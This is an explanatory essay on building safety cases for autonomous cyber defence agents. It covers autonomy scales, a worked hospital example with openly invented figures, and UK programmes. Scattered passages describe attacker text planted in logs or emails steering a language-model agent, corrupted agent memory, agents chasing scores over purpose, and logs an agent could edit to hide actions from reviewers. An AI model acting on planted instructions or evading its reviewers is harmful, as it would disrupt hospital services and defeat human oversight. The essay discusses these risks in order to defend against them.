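# Safety cases for autonomous cyber defence agents, and how the level of autonomy affects them

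## What a defence agent does and what a safety case is

An autonomous cyber defence agent, or defence agent, is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a computer network. It may disconnect an infected computer from the others, disable a stolen account, or wipe a machine so that staff can reinstall it. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers first wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and later for oil platforms, railways and military equipment. A defence agent needs one because the actions that stop an intruder can also disrupt the organisation's own work. For example, disconnecting a hospital's patient records server to block an intruder also prevents doctors from reading the records.

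### Detecting an attack and acting on it

Most security software inspects traffic and files, raises an alert when something looks wrong, and leaves the decision to the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks and responds to them. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint study from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre (CETaS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that researchers had concentrated on autonomy for detection and largely neglected autonomy for action. It gives the example of HermeticWiper, a program that deletes the software a computer needs to start up. Russia released it the evening before its troops crossed into Ukraine in February 2022. Engineers analysed it and circulated a way to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling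 Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war.

Mistakes in the two jobs have different consequences. A mistaken alert wastes some of an analyst's time, but a mistaken response action (a step that changes the defended network) cuts somebody off from a computer or account they were using. If that person was running an operating theatre, the mistake may do more damage than the attack would have.

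Security teams have long automated some responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules such as "if the antivirus reports ransomware on a laptop, isolate the laptop". The engineering contractor Frazer-Nash points out that such rules are hard to scale and to adapt to context. But they make safety much easier to judge, because a reviewer can read them and see in advance which event will trigger which action. Nobody can draw up such a list for a defence agent, so the safety case has to justify confidence in the agent by other means.

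### Two ways to build an agent

An invented hospital will serve to show both. It has 3,000 computers and a security operations centre with two analysts on duty at night.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and adjusts to score higher next time. For cyber defence, the trials take place in a simulated network, which researchers call a gym. A simulated attacker breaks in repeatedly, and the score might drop whenever the attacker takes over a computer or the defender shuts one down needlessly. Suppose a computer on a hospital ward starts opening connections to forty others. The trained agent receives the state of the network as a fixed-length list of numbers, a few for each computer, and chooses one action from a fixed menu (wait, inspect, isolate, reinstall). Here it chooses to isolate the ward computer, almost at once. It gives no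 reason, because what it learned is stored in numerical weights that people find very hard to interpret.

The other kind of agent uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, to operate ordinary security tools. Say the hospital's mail system reports that a payroll clerk has logged in from abroad and set all her mail to forward to an outside address. The agent receives this alert as text and queries the door records, which show that the clerk's badge was used to enter the building ten minutes earlier. It searches for other accounts with logins from the same foreign address, then issues a command to disable the clerk's account and writes a paragraph explaining why. This takes longer than the first agent's choice from a menu, but it leaves a record that an analyst can check against the logs.

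In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from the US Army Cyber Institute, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) judge that agents trained by reinforcement learning do well at quick tactical choices such as containment, but badly at tasks that need context or involve an unfamiliar network. The fixed list of numbers is part of the problem. If the hospital opens a wing with 300 more computers, the list no longer fits and somebody has to retrain the agent. The simulators also tend to assume complete information about the network, whereas real defenders see only part of it, late and with errors. A language-model agent does not need a fixed list, because a new wing only means more text. However, it cannot reliably tell an instruction from text that an attacker has planted in a log or an email.

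According to Dotterrer and colleagues, most current defence agents rely on reinforcement learning. The British government programmes of 2026, described below, use the newest general-purpose models instead. Most published test results may therefore come from reinforcement learning agents, while the pressure to deploy is for agents built on general-purpose models. Whoever writes a safety case should check which kind of agent each piece of evidence came from.

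### The NATO design and its five functions

Much of the thinking about what a defence agent should contain goes back to a NATO research project that ran from 2016 to 2020. The group held a workshop in Prague in October 2017, and among the questions in the workshop report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), is how to ensure that an agent will not take undesirable destructive actions. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, introduces the design that came out of the project. Its name is the title of the chapter, AICA for short, and Kott calls it "a doer, not merely a watcher". The design has five functions:

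1. Sensing and world state identification: the agent collects data about the network and about itself, and compares them with patterns that signal trouble. A ward computer scanning its neighbours would match one.
2. Planning and action selection: one component proposes several responses. Another picks among them in the light of the agent's goals and constraints, strips out steps that do not fit the situation and adds precautions.
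3. Collaboration and negotiation: the agent exchanges information with other agents or with a human command centre, for instance when it cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion alone.
4. Action execution: the agent carries out the plan in order, monitors whether each step completed and what effect it had, and adjusts the plan if something goes wrong.
5. Learning and knowledge improvement: the agent uses its experience to perform better next time.

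Two of these functions, planning and learning, complicate a safety case. When planning, the agent weighs the side effects of an action, but Kott allows that it may have to fall back on simple condition-action rules when time is short. It would then weigh side effects least in the fastest incidents. An agent that keeps learning after approval is no longer quite the agent that the testers examined.

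Kott considers autonomy necessary because human experts are scarce, some attacks unfold in seconds, and capable malware may cut or fake the connection between a machine and the people who monitor it remotely. The argument relies heavily on the last reason, which fits the chapter's main setting, a vehicle or robot with no defender on board. That reason applies less to a hospital, which has analysts in the building and working telephones, so its grounds for letting an agent act alone are speed and staffing. Kott also acknowledges that an agent's action could harm a friendly computer, and holds that the owner must weigh this risk against the losses from doing nothing. The design's safeguards include having the agent predict the consequences of its own actions and, in exceptional cases, contact a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself.

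### What is in use in late 2026

In June 2023 Lohn and colleagues found that no autonomous cyber defence system was in operational use, and they expected the technology to take years. That finding is now out of date, though the current situation is less clear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* divides the defensive uses of AI into hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The division is useful because the three have advanced at different rates.

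AI is already being used to harden live government systems and detect threats to them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across British government systems and to detect possible threats, and that the government is extending the programme. The government's case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, says that a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the science and technology department leads the work. It names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 among the models that had brought a sudden rise in cyber capability. The pilots' results are useful, but they give the author of a safety case little evidence about response actions. "Helped to fix" leaves open whether a model or a person made the change, and neither result involves removing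 an intruder from a running network.

On response, the policy paper *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* treats automated real-time defence as already in operation, on the grounds that even seconds of disruption in an energy system can cause outages. It says organisations are exploring and gradually introducing adaptive and semi-autonomous response. This is compatible with the 2023 finding if most of the automation already in use follows fixed playbooks. A cautious reading is that, as of December 2026, agents that investigate are in use and agents that choose and carry out response actions are being introduced, in numbers that are hard to establish.

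Britain plans to go much further with Cyber Shield. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, describes it as the national programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", where agentic means that the AI pursues a task over many steps. Ministers previewed the idea in April 2026, and the NCSC set out the plan in July. In May, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the NCSC's parent body, described a capability that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time, first with partners in government and critical infrastructure and later in commercial products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered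 “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The agents would start by identifying vulnerabilities and threats and later move towards automated repair, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, so response, the part that most needs a safety case, would come late.

The plan has met with doubts, some of which the NCSC shares, conceding "significant delivery challenges". The practitioners in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* welcome the ambition but list obstacles. Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio expects old infrastructure and slow patching to keep defence well below machine speed. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, says that organisations are mostly breached through weak passwords, poor monitoring and misconfiguration, and that automation will only be as good as an organisation's view of its own systems.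 Most of these critics work for companies that sell security products, which is a reason to discount them a little, but Jepson's point still stands. It also applies to safety cases, because an agent working from an incomplete inventory cannot tell which computer the operating theatre depends on. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that the success of Cyber Shield and a companion programme called NERV, which share £130 million, will depend on execution as well as technology.

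Government agencies also urge caution. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker needs a way in to disable a server, but a defender who wants to disable it has to answer to everyone who uses it. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that Australia's signals agency sees great promise in such agents and wants security, governance and assurance to develop alongside them.

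The NCSC wants users to be confident in the Cyber Shield agents' ability to make "safe, reliable and significant real-time changes", Computer Weekly reports. The plan does not settle what would justify that confidence. Other industries have had to answer the same question about reactors and oil platforms, and they did so with safety cases.

### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry began using safety cases for plant design after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation required them from 1965. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces their wider spread to the Robens Report of 1972, a government review of health and safety law. Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. Two accidents then encouraged the adoption of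 safety cases. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and another on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade of their adoption reportable accidents there had fallen by more than 75%. Safety cases account for only part of that fall, because a disaster of that size also changes an industry in other ways.

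Early safety cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor whose emergency shutdown depended on computers, and they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They therefore required an explicit argument for why the evidence was enough. Authors still buried the argument in prose. In 1995, three researchers whom Rushby quotes complained that, even where a convincing argument existed, "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". That complaint led to the modern form, in which the author lays out the argument claim by claim.

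Safety cases have been used for six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* also lists rail, civil aviation, petrochemicals and healthcare.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence and divides a case into four components: objectives that state what "safe enough" means, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that states the conditions under which the case holds. A safety case differs from a checklist because its conclusion must be about outcomes, not whether the developer followed a standard, and because the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the author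 shows otherwise.

In a safety case, a claim is an assertion, an assumption is something taken as true without proof, and a defeater is a reason that, if true, would make a claim fail.

Authors usually draw the argument as a diagram, commonly in one of two notations: Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, or Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard. CAE's claims, arguments and evidence correspond to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions. The notations also use different shapes, and their arrows run in opposite directions. Rushby finds a more substantial difference in emphasis, since CAE asks for a full written justification of each step, while GSN relies more on the structure of the diagram. He criticises both for not defining exactly what an assumption means. This matters here because when a defence agent gains autonomy, most of the changes to its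 safety case are in the assumptions.

In either notation, the author keeps splitting a claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) lists test results, monitoring reports and code reviews as typical evidence. "Assurance case" is the general term, covering security and other properties as well as safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains a real example, part of a case about criminals misusing an AI model for cyber attacks. It claims that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline, and splits this claim into three sub-claims. A hospital would want a similar claim about its defence agent, but with a limit in minutes rather than days.

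### A case in five lines

The miniature safety case below is for the invented hospital and uses invented figures. An analyst approves each action before the agent carries it out. A serious wrong action is an unwarranted response action that stops an essential service or destroys something nobody can restore.

- Claim: on this hospital's network the agent causes at most one serious wrong action a year.
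- Argument: a serious wrong action happens only if the agent proposes it and an analyst approves it, so the yearly total is the number the agent proposes less the number the analysts stop.
- Evidence: in four months of shadow running, when the agent decided on live data but carried nothing out, 3 of its 600 proposals would have been serious wrong actions.
- Assumption: the analysts stop at least eight in nine of them.
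- Defeater: at night the two analysts on duty face a burst of proposals and approve them unread.

Three serious wrong actions in four months is nine a year, so the assumption is that the analysts stop eight of them to leave one. (Three events are little evidence for a yearly rate.) If the hospital lets the agent act with nobody watching, the claim fails on the same evidence, because it permits one serious wrong action a year and the expected number is nine. The safety case would then need something to replace the analysts, or a much better agent.

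Even a well-made safety case is not a proof. Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure how strong such an argument is, and that reviewers tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues say that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. Evidence that safety cases work is scarce, although most practitioners consider them effective. The hospital's five lines still suggest a modest reason to write one, since they show a reviewer the dependence on two tired analysts.

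As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full safety case for a defence agent. The defence contractor QinetiQ has a test process that gathers evidence on whether military defence agents are safe, but evidence is only one part of a safety case. The closest published work is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which addresses the opposite concern. It provides a template for an "inability" argument, that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to carry out or assist a serious cyber attack.

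The inability argument cannot be applied in full to a defence agent, because an agent that could not disconnect a computer would be harmless but useless. For systems with dangerous abilities, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that effective safeguards are in place, or that the system will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. The hospital can still use part of the inability argument by withholding permissions. An agent that cannot reach the patient-records server, directly or through another system, cannot disconnect it, however bad its judgement, but it cannot defend that server either.

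## Describing the agent, its actions and its autonomy level

The five-line case depends on one descriptive statement, that an analyst approves each action before the agent carries it out. An author therefore has to settle the description before starting the argument. The description has to cover the software, the network, the actions and who decides on each action.

### What belongs in the description

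The description of an agent built on a language model lists the model version, the standing instructions, the tools the agent can operate, the accounts it logs in with and whatever it remembers from one incident to the next. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces many of the new risks of such agents to these additions to the model. For example, an agent with a memory can carry a planted falsehood into its next incident. If the vendor replaces the model or somebody adds a tool, the description is no longer accurate and the safety case may no longer hold.

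In September 2024 six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power and civil aviation, met in Manchester to discuss safety arguments for inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case should state its assumptions about both the system and its surroundings, and should cover fallback modes as well as normal operation. Fallback modes are easy to forget with a defence agent. For example, if the agent asks for approval at 3 a.m. and no analyst answers, waiting gives the intruder more time, but going ahead means the agent never really needed approval.

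Some jobs do not need an agent. Ali and Fransen (2025), in *Set of ACR development guidelines*, written for the Dutch research organisation TNO, argue that autonomy only makes sense where a system has to adapt and its environment varies, and that elsewhere it adds complexity and makes the system harder to understand. For example, a hospital can use a playbook to block every address on a published list of malicious ones, so its safety case does not have to cover an agent doing that job.

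Ali and Fransen also quote NATO's definition of an autonomous system as one that can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control, "although these may still be present". By this definition, an agent can be autonomous even if an analyst approves everything it does. Published scales of autonomy often confuse what an agent is able to do alone with what its owner lets it do alone.

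### What the published scales measure

The oldest autonomy scale still in wide use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which divides control between person and computer into ten steps. At step 1 the person does everything. At steps 2 to 4 the computer offers a full list of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves (step 5), or unless the person vetoes it within a set time (step 6). At steps 7 to 9 the computer acts first, then informs the person every time (step 7), on request (step 8), or only when its program selects the event for reporting (step 9). At step 10 it acts without consulting or informing anyone.

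These steps show who has the final say on a decision, which is the most important information for a safety case. They leave out what the action is, how much harm a mistake would do, and the conditions under which the person decides. For example, an agent that gives a person ten seconds to veto an action and one that gives an hour are both at step 6.

A single number for autonomy also doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have a different level of automation. The paper also points out that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, if an agent gathers and analyses the evidence unsupervised and asks for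 approval only before carrying out an action, the analyst is judging a summary that the agent wrote.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts six grades from the standard scale for self-driving cars. At grade 0 a person works without tools, and at grade 1 the person operates tools by hand. At grade 2 the AI plans and the person executes. Grade 3 systems run complete attack sequences in well-defined scenarios, and grade 4 systems aim to handle a whole security assessment with little intervention. A grade 5 system would need no person under any conditions, which Mayoral-Vilches called aspirational in June 2025. A table shows which of four tasks a system does by itself at each grade: planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them and mitigating them.

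Those are mainly the jobs of a penetration tester, someone an organisation pays to break into its own systems, so the grades mainly measure skill at security testing. Human approval matters only as a limit on the grade, since Mayoral-Vilches places a system that has to wait for a human click at grade 3 at most. The grades do not record whether anyone can reverse an action or how much harm a mistake would do. They also leave unclear whether a grade 4 system acts or only advises, which a defender needs to know. Grades 4 and 5 have the same four ticks in the table, and its caption defines "mitigating" as applying a countermeasure, but the description of grade 4 mentions only suggesting one. In a hospital, a grade 4 system might therefore disconnect a server or only recommend doing so. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) sorts the same grades into three modes of working,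 and it puts grade 4 both in the mode where a person makes the final call and in the one where the system executes independently.

The scale comes with a warning that labels can overstate a tool's autonomy. The company behind XBOW, an AI penetration tester that topped a public leaderboard for finding software flaws, wrote that it "requires no human input", but the company's security team reviewed the findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches, whose firm makes the tool placed at grade 4, argues that a customer who believes such a label may reduce supervision just when the tool needs it.

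The closest match to a defence agent's work is the five-tier framework that Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose. At tier 0 analysts do everything by hand. At tier 1 the AI ranks alerts and recommends actions, and at tier 2 it waits for approval before critical ones. At tier 3 it carries out defined tasks while analysts supervise, and at tier 4 analysts only audit it periodically. A formula connects the tiers to trust:

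A = 1 − (aC + bR)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is the task's risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system. All four are on a scale from 0 to 1. The user chooses the weights a and b. An A of 0.4 to 0.6 means tier 2, and 0.9 or more means tier 4. T is a weighted sum of how well the system explains its output, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

The formula handles the most dangerous actions poorly. If both weights are 0.5 and an action has the highest possible complexity and risk (C = R = 1), the formula reduces to A = T, so trust alone determines the autonomy level. At a trust of 0.5, the action belongs in tier 2, where an analyst must approve it. At a trust of 0.9, it belongs in tier 4, which requires no approval, although a mistake would be just as harmful. Because explanations count towards trust, a system with clearer explanations can also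 gain autonomy without making fewer mistakes. A safety case would need to set a maximum autonomy level for each action that applies regardless of the trust score.

Mohsin and colleagues want autonomy to grow gradually, and they assign it task by task: 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking an address already known to be malicious, and 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating an attack that exploits an unknown flaw. That part of the framework seems right, but trust is the wrong quantity to base a safety case on. Frazer-Nash has tried out different autonomy modes with military users to see how they build trust and encourage adoption. This is useful to know before buying an agent, but a reviewer will ask how many of the agent's mistakes those users would have stopped.

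### Levels 1 to 4

A scale for safety cases can be simpler than any of these, because it only has to record the human checks between the agent's decision and its effect on the network. At Level 1, the agent advises and a person acts. At Level 2, the agent acts after a person approves each action. At Level 3, it acts immediately while a person watches and can stop or undo the action. At Level 4, it chooses its own methods and acts without real-time supervision, and people review its actions afterwards.

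| Level | Ten steps (undersea vehicles) | Six grades (security testing) | Five tiers (operations centres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 2, or 3 where people do the mitigating | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 at most | 2, for the actions that need approval |
| 3 | 6, and 7 if somebody is watching | 4 | 3, if somebody is watching |
| 4 | 7 if the message waits until morning, 8 and 9 | 4 | 3 with periodic review only, and 4 |

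The match is rough. Step 6, the timed veto, looks like approval but belongs at Level 3, because the action goes ahead if the analyst does not respond. Advance approval of a whole category ("isolate any laptop with ransomware") is not Level 2 either, since no person has looked at the particular laptop. Tier 3 spans two Levels because its analysts may supervise "through periodic review", and a weekly review comes too late to stop an action.

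Grade 5 and step 10 have no counterpart among the levels. For Mayoral-Vilches, even delayed human review counts as involvement and rules out grade 5, and at step 10 the computer ignores people altogether. Level 4 still includes human review, so it needs a complete log that the agent cannot edit; otherwise, reviewers see only what the agent reports.

A vendor's "Level 3" could therefore mean many different things. The buyer should ask what happens between the agent's decision and the command, and what happens if nobody responds.

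### Why each action needs its own level

Most defence agents will work at several Levels at once. Lohn and colleagues sketch a chart of possible levels of autonomy with two axes, the complexity of the action and the impact of errors. These should be assessed separately because a complex action isn't always a high-impact one. Tracing an intruder through a month of logs is complex, but a mistake doesn't disconnect anyone. Wiping a machine takes one short command but may destroy the only copy of some data. Complexity affects how often the agent will be wrong, and so how much testing it needs, but in a safety case the impact of errors should usually set the Level because it affects how much a wrong decision matters.

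Lohn and colleagues list stopping a service and wiping a user's computer as risky actions, and note that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without further approval. An agent at Level 3 may therefore have more freedom than the analyst watching it. Lohn and colleagues also ask whether some actions should always require a person's authorisation, and suggest setting separate testing and assurance requirements for each level of autonomy. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) matches three degrees of autonomy to individual security tasks, but nobody has tested that scheme on a live network.

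The chart has no axis for urgency, which is the main reason to give an agent any autonomy. Waiting for approval does little harm when an intruder is copying out large files over several hours or moving slowly to escape notice, and Lohn and colleagues give both as examples of attacks that people can keep up with. It does much more harm when ransomware is spreading from one computer to the next. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the American edition of the same study, suggests that the permitted autonomy might vary with the threat, as the American military's DEFCON alert levels do. That is sensible, but the safety case must then also justify how the alert level is set. If a high alert moves an action from Level 2 to Level 3, an attacker who can trigger the alert can also remove the approval step. CSET mentions the alternative of slowing the network down during an attack so that people can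 keep pace.

### The worked example: a hospital group

The illustrative example from here on is a hospital group with 4,000 devices, as invented as the single hospital before it and again with two analysts at night. The group wants to run a defence agent built on a language model, which operates the security tools already in place. It has six actions. Reading logs changes nothing on the network. The other five are response actions, and the agent makes 60 response decisions a day, each of them a choice of one of the five. The group proposes these Levels:

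| Action | What a mistake could do | Undoing it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Expose private data to the agent | Nothing to reverse on the network | 4 |
| Block an outside internet address | Cut off a supplier, such as a laboratory sending test results | Minutes | 3 |
| Isolate an office computer | Stop one person's work | Minutes | 3 |
| Disable an account | Lock out a doctor, or halt software that logs in with the account | Minutes, once somebody notices | 2 |
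| Isolate a clinical server | Take patient records or scans away from a whole site | Minutes to reconnect, hours to catch up | 2 |
| Wipe a machine | Destroy data that has no backup | Impossible without a backup | 1 |

Isolation appears twice because the same command has very different effects on an office computer and a clinical server. If the group's inventory is wrong, an office desktop that also runs the pharmacy's label printer will be in the wrong row.

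A reviewer could dispute several of these choices. Blocking an address is usually harmless, but if the address belongs to the outside laboratory, the mistake may meet the definition of a serious wrong action. Keeping clinical servers at Level 2 protects the patient records from the agent but leaves them exposed to ransomware until an analyst responds. The table also covers only single actions. Isolating one office computer is a nuisance, but isolating 300 in a minute closes the outpatient department, so office computers need a limit on how many the agent can isolate as well as a Level for the action.

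### Seven assumptions and how heavily each level relies on them

A safety case for this agent makes seven assumptions, whatever the agent's Levels, and each assumption needs its own test. The table rates how much the case depends on each one. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured this.

| Assumption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests resemble reality | Little: a person weighs the advice | Some: the analyst may spot a misfit | Much: errors reach the live network | Most: tests stand in for supervision |
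| Trial data suffice | Little: advice alone changes nothing | Some: approval filters errors | Much: some harm precedes any correction | Most: the agent's own error rate decides |
| People catch errors in time | Much: a person must reject bad advice | Most: approval is the main safeguard | Much: and within minutes or seconds | None: review follows the harm |
| Technical limits bound the harm | Some: the agent must be unable to act | Some: it must be unable to skip approval | Much: limits hold until a person steps in | Most: nothing else stops an action |
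| Inputs can be trusted | Little: a person can check the source | Some: the analyst sees the agent's selection | Much: a planted message can trigger an action | Most: nobody questions the input |
| The agent keeps to its task | Little: it can only advise | Some: each step is visible beforehand | Much: a person must notice it straying | Most: it chooses its own methods |
| The approved system is the one running | Little: a person still judges the result | Some: approvers rely on its past record | Much: a change takes effect at once | Most: a change may go unnoticed |

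In six of the rows, the safety case has to show more as autonomy increases, but in the row about people the burden peaks at Level 2. At Level 1 somebody has to carry out the action and will probably think about it while doing so, whereas at Level 2 they only have to click. At Level 3 the person does less but has to do it faster. At Level 4 the row is empty, and the safety case has to make up for this in the other six. The regulators in Abeywickrama and colleagues' paper reached a similar view about robots, that the case must include safety mechanisms that account for the absence of human oversight.

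The second row shows how much that can be. An agent that makes sixty decisions a day makes 21,900 a year. Suppose the group accepts one serious wrong action a year and, as in the five-line case, its analysts stop eight in nine of those the agent proposes. The agent may then propose nine serious wrong actions a year, or one in about 2,400 decisions. If nobody can stop them, it may propose only one in 21,900, so the trial data have to support an error rate nine times lower.

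Some of the reasoning for the last three rows comes from Su and colleagues, who sort language-model agents into five stages. Attacks through planted instructions appear at the second stage, and corrupted memory and misused tools at the third. The fourth adds a tendency to pursue a high score at the expense of the purpose behind it. The stages describe how an agent is built, not how closely anyone supervises it. The hospital group could run a third-stage agent at Level 1, and its memory would be just as easy to corrupt, but a person would stand between the corrupted memory and the network.

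The safeguards in these rows can also fail together. An attacker who plants a false message in a log breaks the assumption about inputs, and may also steer the agent away from its task and leave the analyst with a tidy but mistaken summary. Counting these as three independent safeguards overstates the strength of the safety case.

The group's agent works at four Levels, so the column to use depends on the action. Wiping a machine falls under Level 1 and isolating an office computer under Level 3. In the last row, however, the most demanding column applies to the whole agent, because all six actions come from one program and the group cannot run the approved version for some actions and a different version for the rest. Here that column is Level 4, which the group chose for reading logs. The group could argue for Level 3 instead because reading changes nothing, but only if what the agent reads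 cannot affect what it does next.

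## Stating the main claim and listing the harms a defender can cause

The main claim of the hospital group's safety case is that the defence agent, on the network and at the Levels already described, takes at most one serious wrong action a year. The author has to define these terms before collecting evidence, because almost any result can seem to support a vague claim.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), working at Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl, wrote templates for safety cases about autonomous systems that use machine learning. They want every requirement to be unambiguous and verifiable, among other qualities. The main claim is ambiguous and cannot be verified until they define two of its terms.

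The term "essential service" needs to be defined by a list. The group might include patient records, scans, laboratory results, prescribing and the emergency telephone line, and count any interruption to one of them that lasts ten minutes or more.

The group counts an action as "not warranted" if investigators later find that there was no attack, or that a milder action would have stopped it. The second condition covers an agent that wipes a machine when isolating it would have been enough. Judging the action by the information the agent had at the time would be fairer to the agent, but a site loses its scans either way, and an agent that kept making reasonable but wrong guesses could stop essential services every week without violating the claim.

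The count includes wrong actions that an analyst approved, since the claim covers the agent and its human checks together.

### Choosing the target

The group's board has to choose the figure of one a year, because it can't be derived from measurement. Lohn and colleagues recommend setting initial targets for capability and trustworthiness that match the risk of the decisions an agent may make. The group can therefore set a strict limit on stopping patient records and a much looser one on isolating healthy office computers.

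The group may still have to reduce a risk that meets the target. Bloomfield and colleagues follow the British defence rule that a risk must be tolerable and also "as low as reasonably practicable", which obliges the owner to add any control whose cost and effort are reasonable. Suppose a serious wrong action costs the group £200,000, and a £20,000 correction of its inventory would cut the rate of such actions from one a year to one every two years. The correction would save an average of £100,000 a year, so the group should pay for it even though it already meets the target.

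Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that society may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a traditional one. If so, the group could not justify two serious wrong actions a year merely by showing that its analysts take at least as many.

An agent that never acts would meet this claim perfectly, so the safety case also needs to claim that the group's total losses from attacks and mistaken responses are lower with the agent than without it.

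### What to compare the agent with

"Without it" could mean no defender at all, a human team or fixed rules, and the choice can decide the result. In an invented example, attacks cost the group £3 million a year with no defender, £900,000 with its current analysts and playbooks, and £500,000 with the agent. Each serious wrong action costs another £200,000, and the analysts cause one a year. If the agent caused four a year, its total would be £1.3 million, which is far less than the £3 million with no defender but more than the £1.1 million the group loses now.

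Comparing the agent with no defender is therefore too easy a test for an organisation that already has a security team. The human team is a fairer comparison, but few organisations know how often their own analysts disconnect the wrong machine. Before the agent arrives, the organisation should count those mistakes in its incident records, using the same definition it will use for the agent. Otherwise it will have only a vague impression of its analysts' errors to compare with exact figures for the agent's.

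Fixed rules are the hardest alternative to beat on some actions because a playbook can isolate a computer as quickly as an agent can. Speed is then no reason to prefer the agent, and its use has to be justified by better results on incidents that the rules handle badly. The group should compare the agent with its realistic alternative, the analysts and playbooks it has now. It should do this separately for each action, because the agent may be better at spotting stolen accounts but no better at blocking addresses.

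### Splitting the claim

In Adelard's templates the top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", meaning that it meets its safety requirements well enough for the people responsible to sign it off. Bloomfield and colleagues split this into three parts, which for the hospital group become:

1. The safety requirements cover every serious harm the agent could cause.
2. The agent meets those requirements on the day it goes into service.
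3. It will go on meeting them as the network, the attackers and the agent itself change.

The requirements in the first part must be well-defined, complete and valid. For example, "The agent shall not isolate a clinical server without an analyst's approval" is well-defined, but a set containing only this requirement would be incomplete, because the agent could also stop the service by disabling the account that the server's software logs in with. The set would be invalid if analysts approved so many mistaken isolations that the remaining risk was still intolerable.

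For the other two parts, the group can use the six requirements that Lohn and colleagues gathered from interviews with experts inside and outside government. The table restates each one as a sub-claim for the hospital agent and shows what happens to it at Level 4. The last column and the wording of the sub-claims are illustrative.

| Requirement | Sub-claim for the hospital agent | At Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
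| Transferability | It performs as well on the group's network as on the test network | A poor match shows up first as harm |
| Directability | An analyst can redirect or stop it within a minute | Nobody is there to do so |
| Observability | Analysts see each action, and the grounds for it, as it happens | Nobody is looking |
| Auditability | A log that the agent cannot edit records each decision and the reasons for it | The log is the main human check, after the event |
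| Security | An intruder cannot steal the agent or take it over | A takeover may last until the next review |
| Adaptability | It copes with kinds of attack that appear after approval | A decline may go unnoticed until the next review |

Directability and observability protect the hospital only if somebody is present to use them. A vendor could truthfully report that its agent has a stop button and a live display, but neither would prevent a wrong action at 3 a.m. with nobody at the desk.

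The main claim also depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much damage one mistake can do, but none of the six requirements covers either. Lohn and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive. The group should add one sub-claim that the agent proposes few enough serious wrong actions, and another that technical limits cap the effect of any one of them.

### What weakens without an operator

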